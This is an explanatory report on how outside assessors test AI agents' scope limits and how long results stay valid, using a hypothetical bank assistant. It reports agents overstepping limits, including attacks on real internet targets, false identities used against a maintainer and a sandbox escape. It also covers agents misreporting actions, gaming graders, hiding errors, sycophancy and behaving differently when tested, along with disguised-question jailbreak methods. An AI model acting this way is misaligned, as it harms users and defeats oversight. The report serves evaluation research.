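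Assessors who start a fresh conversation for every question also miss that earlier questions can make a model less likely to refuse later ones. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that the human resources assistant was likely to answer, and followed each with further tests in the same conversation. Refusals of disguised follow-ups fell sharply in all five models they tried, from 68.9% to 2.8% for Llama-3.3 and from 92.9% to 29.2% for Mistral 24B. Refusals of direct follow-ups fell sharply in three of the models, including Llama-3.3, where they dropped from 99.6% to 53.0%, and barely changed in the other two.

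A customer who gets one medical answer from the bank's assistant may therefore get the next one much more easily. The bank's ten stray answers a month could all come in two long conversations about medication, which would be worse than ten isolated remarks.

### How far fixes generalise

If developers fix only what is on the list, their products should do well on published tests and badly on new ones, and some do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests filters for harmful requests on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, was 91% accurate on the published prompts but 34% accurate on the new ones. A likely explanation is overfitting, in which a system learns particular examples instead of the general rule, perhaps because the published prompts or similar ones were in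 its training data.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.3 points on the same comparison. A sample of 145 is small, but chance can't explain a 57-point drop, and if the new prompts were much harder, Granite should have fallen further too. So how well fixes generalise varies greatly between products, and an assessor can measure this by adding new questions to the old ones and reporting the results for each set separately.

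Failures can also be easy to fix once somebody has measured them. Lei and colleagues added a short reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to its instructions before responding. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, while its acceptance rate on in-scope questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. This is a strong point in favour of audits, because a vendor who learned from one that its agent answered 96% of disguised questions could have fixed most of the problem with a few sentences.

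With the same reminder, Gemma-3 27B refused many more disguised tests but accepted only 37% of in-scope questions, down from 74%. Lei and colleagues also trained two models on 2,000 examples of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, after which one of them, Qwen-3 4B, refused only 2.9% of direct tests, down from 59.6%. A vendor therefore can't assume a repair worked, and a retest has to cover ordinary questions as well as the failures that prompted the repair.

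Developers also don't reliably fix the failures on the list. Plain off-topic questions are about the most obvious test of scope, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of them and Llama-3.3 answered 30%. A few hundred direct questions would have exposed both failures. Known failures recur across companies and model generations, so an audit that tests only for them can still keep the worst agents off the market, but it is much less useful for choosing among the agents that pass.

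### Overstepping on ordinary tasks

Disguised questions are attempts to get a forbidden answer, but an agent that takes actions can overstep while doing what it was asked. The more recent studies are mostly about this second problem. *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents on software projects, and 64.6% of all runs ended in some kind of harm, while only 2.2% ended in a justified refusal. Many of the requests were harmless, so refusing them would have been wrong, and an assessor who only checked whether the agent refused bad requests would have called those runs safe.

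*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents refrain from acting when they should. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

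The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Models that were better at tasks were not much better at holding back. The tasks test judgement about when to act, not off-topic answers, but several resemble failures that could happen at a bank. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required check was missing and then made $500 transfers without authorisation.

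In 115 runs, or 2.6%, an agent took the action and then claimed it had not. A grader who read only the final message would count these as successes. Liu and colleagues also inspected the record of the agent's commands, which exposed 98 of the 115 runs. An assessor of the bank's assistant should likewise check the command record to see whether the £500 refund went through, instead of trusting the assistant's statement that it declined.

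Even a check on actions can be too narrow. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study from a security firm, gave eight models tasks that they could complete only by crossing a stated boundary. An automatic check treated proof that the agent had completed the task as the sign of a violation. Another model then read the full record of the remaining runs and found 331 more violations, equal to about 23% of the 1,440 runs with a stated boundary. In these runs, the agent had crossed the boundary without finishing the task or without submitting the result.

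The second model sometimes raised false alarms, so the true number may be somewhat lower than 331. After counting both kinds of violation, Caldwell and colleagues estimated that the models stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Agents would probably do better in ordinary work, where they can usually finish a task without breaking a rule. Models with very similar technical ability also differed widely in how well they stayed in scope, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

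### Ways of looking beyond the list

Assessors can update the list of failures they test for. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, although a new edition does not necessarily bring new test questions. Naphade and colleagues (2026) show in *AIR-BENCH Live* how an assessor might automate the updates. Their software searches 16 sources of law and policy for newly described harms, sorts these into existing or new categories, and writes prompts for them, and people review some of the steps. The first update added 21 categories to the existing 314 and rewrote all the old prompts.

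On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten English prompts lowered the safety scores of 14 models by 0.06 on average. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20, while several others hardly changed, so an out-of-date list would have overstated the safety of some models much more than others. The new categories still come from laws and official guidance, so somebody had already noticed these dangers. For the bank's assistant, updating the list from customers' questions would probably be more useful than updating it from legislation.

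Assessors can also keep their tests unpublished so that developers can't train on them, which addresses the kind of overfitting that Qwen3Guard seems to have had. The protection may last only one round, because the vendor's logs will contain every question the assessor sent. Secrecy also makes it harder for a buyer to judge whether the questions were any good, and it does not stop a model from recognising a test by its style.

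Software can supply new questions for each round. AgentAbstain's program can generate tasks on demand, and three reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes another system for generating test scenarios, including simulated attackers that adapt, and applies it to 12 agents. But AgentAbstain's new tasks would still fall into the same eight categories. They would reveal whether an agent had memorised old answers, but not whether it had a kind of failure missing from the taxonomy.

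Finding new kinds of failure takes open-ended red teaming, in which skilled testers have a goal but no fixed list of tests and follow up whatever looks promising. In a small example, after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had scored well on their benchmark, Lei and colleagues reworded an out-of-scope programming request further and got both ChatGPT and Claude Opus to answer it. They conclude that a high score is "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. One success against each model shows that a score of 97 doesn't mean the boundary holds, though it doesn't give a failure rate. More generally, defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt.

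Open-ended testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and time, so finding nothing means little unless the same team has broken weaker systems. Its results are also hard to compare across audits, whereas giving vendors' systems the same 3,351 questions lets assessors rank them. A sensible audit would use fixed questions to compare vendors and an open-ended search to find unexpected failures.

A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for failures they report, would bring in a wider range of ideas than a small team of assessors has. A bank's customers include pharmacists, and one of them may well think of a disguise that a security tester would not. But if the programme receives few reports, that may mean only that few people tried. The vendor also decides which reports to pay for, and it may not pay for one about a harmless answer on ibuprofen, even though that answer shows the boundary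 has failed.

Incident reporting would let vendors and assessors learn from failures in real use, including kinds that no tester imagined, but it works best when someone has a reason to complain. A customer who is correctly told not to take ibuprofen with warfarin has none, so the bank may never hear about it. Monitoring could find some of these cases. *Be responsible in your answers! Monitoring out-of-domain behaviors in domain-specific LLMs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a model's internal states during use for signs that it has left its subject, and suggests that it refuse. The paper reports high rejection rates. The tool needs access to the model's internals, which a vendor that rents its model from another company may not have. Such a vendor could still have people read a random sample of conversations every month, which would also give the next assessor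 real examples to test.

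## How long does a test result stay valid?

Suppose an assessor tests the bank's assistant in January with varied questions, plenty of disguises and a careful grader, and finds almost nothing wrong. In February the vendor moves the assistant to a newer model, and in March the bank adds a travel insurance guide to the documents it reads. The certificate is still current in April, but nobody has tested the version customers now use. The January result describes one configuration at one time, and its value as evidence about April depends on what has changed since.

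### What can change after a test

The vendor can replace the underlying model, or its supplier can alter it. The vendor can also change the instructions in an afternoon. While tidying them up, it might delete a short reminder like the one that got Llama-3.3 to refuse most disguised questions, and presumably most of the added refusals would be lost. New tools also let the assistant take new actions. If the vendor lets it update customers' addresses, the January tests of refunds provide no evidence about whether it will change the wrong customer's address.

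Many agents look up documents before they answer, so a new document can change an answer even if the software stays the same. For example, if a bank adds a travel insurance guide that recommends vaccinations, its assistant could repeat that medical advice. If outsiders can edit any of the documents, they can also plant instructions in them.

What users ask for can change even if the whole configuration stays fixed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. If the bank's customers start treating its assistant as a general chatbot, out-of-scope requests might rise from 1% of conversations to 5%. At the same failure rate of 0.1%, stray answers would rise from ten a month to fifty. The failure rate could also rise if the assistant handles the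 new kinds of requests badly.

A test result can also go out of date because attackers find new methods. A way to disguise requests published in March may work on an assistant that resisted every attack the assessor knew in January. New users and new attacks don't appear in the vendor's record of changes, so a rule to retest whenever the system changes will miss both.

### A simple model of test intervals

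Suppose that material changes, meaning those large enough that they might affect behaviour, arrive at random at an average rate λ, and that each test covers only the configuration the assessor saw. The chance that no change has arrived by time t after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval T between tests gives the expected share of time that customers spend on a tested configuration:

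(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The expected share on an untested configuration is therefore

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

| Average rate of change | Annual tests | Quarterly tests | Weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| One a month | 92% | 68% | 11% |
| One a week | 98% | 92% | 37% |

If a system changes once a month on average, a test result applies to the live system for about a month on average. An annual test therefore covers about one month in twelve, and a quarterly test, which AIUC-1 requires, covers about one month in three. By the day before the next quarterly test, there is a 95% chance that something has changed. If the changes are independent, the overall rate of change λ is the sum of the rates for the model, instructions, tools and documents, so an agent whose model rarely changes can still have a high λ.

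Most untested changes probably don't affect the boundary, and some improve it. If one change in twenty breaks it and only the next test reveals the break, the same formula applies with λ/20 in place of λ. At one change a month, the boundary would be broken about 25% of the time under annual tests, 7% under quarterly tests and 0.6% under weekly ones. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and a buyer could ask how often the vendor's past updates have failed a retest to get a better one.

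Vendors choose when to release changes, so real changes don't arrive at random. If a vendor saves its changes for one release a quarter and has the assessor test each release before customers get it, four tests a year bring the untested share from its own changes down to nearly zero. If it releases everything the day after each test, that share is close to 100%.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

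OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from monitoring early use. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

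OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined badly. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this kind of interaction.

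The faulty GPT-4o update was live for about five days, so a quarterly test on a randomly chosen day would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of falling in that period. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, so anyone relying on ChatGPT had little reason to retest. The case shows that an update can pass a retest and still change behaviour for the worse. It doesn't show that an outside audit of scope would have failed, because sycophancy isn't a scope failure and the tests were OpenAI's own. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each was a chance for something to go wrong.

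### Models that change without a new name

Software companies often rent a model through an API, which lets their programs send it requests. Many providers offer endpoints (addresses for these requests) that are supposed to serve a fixed version. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2022, before chatbots became common, that a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested had shifted significantly. In 2023 they compared openly different versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, so their results could not show whether models also change without notice.

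Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced model changes. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities of the model's most likely choices. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent sets of 24 readings and flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's normal variation. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of extra training.

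Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, customers of an agent tested quarterly would be using an untested model about 10% of the time, even if the agent's vendor changed nothing. The rate ranged from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's endpoints were observed for a total of 6.9 endpoint-years, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, if the endpoints change independently. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models that anyone can download.

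No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius told the researchers it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the jumps probably reflected a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. But the strict threshold may have missed smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues could use the method only on endpoints that reveal probabilities, which made up 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models.

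*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The method uses prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability, so that a tiny change in the model can alter which one it produces. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same limited access.

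Some changes happen without anyone in authority deciding to make them. In three incidents in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded its Claude models' answers that year. Chauvin and colleagues write that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A vendor whose agent used that model could truthfully have recorded no changes.

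### When the API serves a different model

A provider can also advertise one model and serve another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models, often at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They compared each endpoint's answers with the fingerprint of the advertised model, meaning its characteristic pattern of responses. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 84% accurate through Google's own API and about 37% accurate through the resellers. A fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence of which model answered, but an accuracy gap that large matters to users whatever the cause.

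These figures don't apply to official channels, which a bank's vendor has good reasons to use, but they do give the bank a reason to ask where the vendor gets its model. Zhang and colleagues also point out that passing their checks during one period does not show that an endpoint will stay consistent afterwards.

Checking a dishonest provider is harder. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), such a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, or mix real and substitute answers at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes using natural questions, each sent only once, so that the provider is less likely to spot the check. Outside auditors have limited means to investigate further because they typically see only the interface that users see, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification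 for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes.

### Retesting after changes and monitoring in use

A vendor can retest whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools or filters, before customers get the new version, rather than waiting for the next quarter. The number of requests it needs depends on how low a failure rate it wants to detect. If 300 varied requests produce no failures, the vendor can rule out failure rates above about 1%, which is enough to catch the large rise in failures that might follow a deleted reminder. Checking the bank's tolerance of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. A vendor could reasonably run the small set after every edit and the large one after a change of model.

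Somebody still has to decide which changes deserve a retest, and that judgement can be wrong. After withdrawing its "fairly subtle" update, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A supplier's silent changes won't trigger a retest unless the vendor watches for them. The hourly check with the letter "x" would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, so a vendor could use it to watch for changes and run a fuller test when it detects one.

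Runtime monitoring examines the agent's conversations with customers as they happen. It can detect changes in how users behave and new ways of disguising out-of-scope requests, which retesting after changes would miss. The bank's million conversations a month include about 2,300 out-of-scope requests a week, so nine days of traffic would supply the 3,000 needed to check the 0.1% tolerance. Those requests are hard to find among roughly 300,000 conversations, and the answers are hard to grade correctly. Monitoring also finds failures only after they have reached customers, which is too late for errors such as sending a customer's savings to a stranger.

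### ETSI's continuous conformity assessment

ETSI, a European standards body, combined scheduled tests, retests and monitoring into one procedure in January 2026. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, argues that a snapshot may be adequate for systems that change slowly but not for machine learning. Its steps, applied to the bank's assistant, would be:

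- **A0, scoping:** The organisation collects the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards and its own policies. One might be that the assistant doesn't answer medical questions.
- **A1, operationalisation:** It turns each requirement into a metric with a threshold, a method of measurement and a frequency, and records them in a file that software can read. The metric might be the share of medical questions that the assistant answers, with a limit of 0.1%.
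- **A2, evidence gathering:** Software collects logs, test results and other records, and calculates the metric.
- **A3, analysis:** Software compares the result with the threshold and lists any breach as a finding.
- **A4, reporting:** The system's conformity status is updated, and the people concerned receive a report.
- **A5, follow-up:** The organisation corrects the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

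A2 to A5 then repeat. A new cycle can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to a warning sign such as a drop in performance. In one of ETSI's examples, software checks every week and at each deployment whether an assistant that summarises support tickets leaks personal data. The assistant passes in the sample report, with leaks in 0.3% of outputs and log entries against a limit of 0.5%. In another example, a sales-forecasting program fails a daily check because recent data no longer resemble its training data. This can happen without any change to the program, so such a check can detect a change in the users.

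ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically as results arrive. For any failure the metrics cover, this would greatly shorten the time a buyer relies on an outdated result. ETSI presents the method as one way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, which does not require it. The examples are only illustrations, and ETSI offers no data on how well the method works in practice.

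The provider still chooses the metrics and thresholds and runs the measurements, although any outside auditor must verify or accept its plan. The assessment also leaves out any risk the provider decides to accept. If the bank's vendor accepted the risk of stray tax advice, the assistant could give such advice every day and still have a clean conformity status.

### What continuous checks leave to periodic assessment

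In April 2026 Australia's financial regulator, APRA, criticised large financial companies for relying on point-in-time and sample-based checks of models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with the criticism but rejects the conclusion that continuous checks can replace periodic audits. Brown has a commercial interest in this view because he runs a company that sells audits of AI systems, but ETSI's text supports him. It requires people to review and approve the measurement plan before the cycle starts and again after significant changes, and each approval is a judgement made on a particular day.

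Brown adds that a monitor is also software, often another AI model, so someone independent has to test at some point whether it works. This seems right, but one test won't be enough, because monitors can drift too. If a supplier alters the model that grades the bank's conversations, the grader may start missing failures, and the reported failure rate will fall even though the assistant has not improved. An assessor could check for this by regularly adding known failures to the conversations and counting how many the monitor catches.

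Continuous checks also measure only what somebody has turned into a metric. OpenAI's release process, for example, had no metric for sycophancy. A monitor that counts medical answers won't detect that the assistant has begun to advise customers on divorce, even if it runs every hour instead of every week.

Periodic assessments can go deeper because they happen less often. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed one in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), in which outsiders interview a system's leaders, developers and users, and the people it affects. The assessors also examine data, models and test results, score the work against a table of good practice, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their views. They report early evidence that it finds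 problems specific to each system, although two trials are too few to show how reliably. Assessors could not repeat all those interviews every week, but they might learn from one that the vendor's staff edit the assistant's instructions without review, which would be a reason to distrust every later test result.

Some findings also stay valid longer than others, so a buyer doesn't need to retest them all at the same interval. The £50 refund limit is part of the payment system, and if nobody changes that code for a year, last year's inspection is still good evidence. The assistant's refusal to discuss ibuprofen depends on a model and a page of instructions, either of which could change next week.

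## What have outside evaluations of the most capable models caught, missed and changed?

Many commercial agents run on frontier models, the most capable AI models available. Government institutes and non-profit organisations test these models, often with more expertise and deeper access than an assessor of the bank's assistant would have. Their record is therefore a rough guide to how well outside testing works under good conditions. It also includes model failures far more serious than an out-of-scope answer about ibuprofen.

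### Out-of-scope actions in AISI's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures what frontier models could do for a skilled attacker. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to break in and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the comparison involved 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such out-of-scope actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

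Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 runs (3%). The other five models did not overstep in the remaining 44 runs, but each had only about nine runs, and a model as prone to overstepping as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of not overstepping in nine. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

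The conditions were unusual in that AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within its scope, but agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing filters.

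Willison's objection is a good reason not to treat 10 in 122 as a failure rate for ordinary use, and AISI doesn't treat it as one. The result still matters because AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training (training to act as people intend) not to deceive strangers on the internet, and it now knows that this was a mistake.

AISI found this out partly by luck. The evaluation measured whether agents could solve the range, not whether they stayed in scope. The first sign was unusual data leaving a test system, which AISI's general security monitoring detected on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. An assessor who looked only at the scores could easily have missed the behaviour.

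AISI then drew on past incidents to test deliberately for similar behaviour, in simulations with no connection to live systems. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release, again with the filters off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Under stricter instructions that limited it to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

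Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Some of the 29.2% may therefore be due to the vague reply as well as to a disregard for limits. An assessor of the bank's assistant must likewise decide what a script should reply when the assistant asks whether it may refund £500.

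OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions in realistic office settings.

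Both sets of results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would think that Astra had largely solved the problem, while one who saw only AISI's would think that it was more than four times as likely to overstep as its predecessor. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for outside evaluation, because AISI tested a situation in which the newer model did worse, which OpenAI's headline figures did not show. According to Socket, OpenAI described the outside findings in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, but left them out of the launch announcement.

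AISI's September test was another case of testing for known failures. The testers knew what to look for from an incident in July, and they found it in the next model. AISI says that a full assessment would also have to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, and calls this an urgent and open technical question.

### The Hugging Face attack and the timing of tests

Also in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. According to Willison, the model was trying to steal the test answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how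 the test scored them.

After the attack, three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both safety non-profits), spent six days at OpenAI to understand what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Axios writes of thousands of agents, but METR's August 2026 report puts the number at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack.

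Developers often invite outsiders to test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened inside the company at an earlier stage of development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." An agent can do damage once it has the ability and some route to the outside world, and developers may give it both long before the public can use it. AISI's incident also supports this, since it took place in a research environment with configurations that nobody could buy.

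Testing only the final version of a model can also miss how it came to behave as it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An assessor who sees only the finished model's answers might never see such notes.

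Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn, but argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming (a model secretly working toward its own ends) and apply that skill across several companies. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI had already suggested testing at several points in a model's life, including when a model still in training overtakes the best existing ones.

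This argument is weaker for the bank, which is buying a finished agent and wants to know how it will treat customers. The final version is the right one to test for that purpose, and AISI exposed Astra's behaviour by testing it before release. The timing would become a problem if the vendor tried out an unaudited assistant on real accounts, because a customer could lose money before the assessor began testing.

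### What evaluation awareness does to a passed test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that it did so in 1–2% of test runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and in 20.6% for experimental models undergoing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Some models searched their environment for the program that would grade them and reasoned about which answer it would reward.

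Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they added it. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behaviour.

We can estimate how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of the test requests and behaves perfectly on those. If its failure rate on the rest is q, the assessor will observe a failure rate of (1 − a)q. The rule of three then gives, for n clean tests,

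q ≤ 3 / ((1 − a)n).

With 5,000 independent tests, the upper bound rises only from 0.06% to about 0.076% if the model recognises 20.6% of the requests as tests, but it rises to 6% if the model recognises 99% of them.

The formula assumes that the model recognises each test request independently, which is probably too generous. Tests from one assessor tend to share a style, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose a robust model always passes, while a flawed model has a 90% chance of recognising the whole set and passing, and otherwise fails. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is robust by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which makes it almost worthless as evidence, and more tests in the same style would not help. If the chance of recognition is 20%, a pass multiplies the odds by five.

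The true value of a is also hard to know, because counting remarks in the written reasoning misses any model that recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access to models.

Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, a conclusion quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo could decline to interpret the result, but a certifier with the same evidence would have to decide whether the model had passed.

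Hiding the signs of a test is difficult, especially from an agent that can explore its environment. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place.

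More realistic tests seem possible. Also in April, AISI published a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated laboratory. Nexairi, a secondary source, reports that the models couldn't reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, and that AISI found no confirmed sabotage in the four models it tested. But two of the models often refused to engage with the research tasks. Those runs provide little evidence about sabotage, because a model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it.

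Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a network for a simulation may attack it more freely than it would attack a real one. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. It had a similar doubt about its July incident, where it found mixed evidence on how far the agent mistook the real world for part of the exercise. So a buyer can't assume that a model will behave either worse or better in use than in the test.

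All these results concern serious misconduct by frontier models, and a bank's assistant may answer a question about ibuprofen the same way in a test as it would for a customer. But some assessors use exam questions, which look nothing like a customer's message, and a model could easily tell the two apart. Questions drawn from real conversations would be harder to recognise as tests.

### From the test to ordinary use

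Test results may not carry over to ordinary use even if the model never detects the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in the same article that evaluations become less accurate as they widen from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

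Conversation length is one source of variation. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can change the context gradually or keep rephrasing a request until the model answers. This fits the OffTopicEval experiments, where one out-of-scope answer made further ones much more likely in most of the models.

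Money also limits how closely a test can resemble reality. AISI has shown that raising an agent's compute limit changes how capable it appears, so a cheap test may underestimate what the agent could do with a larger budget. Realistic cyber tests may need zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. One tester told Axios that information about a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that his team would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

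Assessors also make mistakes when they set up tests. AISI's December 2026 test measured capability, not scope. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But an error in a router's settings let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network also had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. But AISI noted that the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a person steering the agent.

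AISI published these conditions, so readers can discount the result accordingly. The buyer of a certified agent would need the assessor's report to do the same.

In 2024 AISI described an outside evaluation as a snapshot and judged the science too new for evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. Methods have improved since then, but AISI's questions are harder than the bank's because the agents are more capable and the possible harms are much larger.

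### What companies did with the findings

An evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the results. On 18 November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the first large count of what happened next, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. The Belfer Center is a policy research centre at Harvard University. They narrowed the evidence in four steps:

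1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
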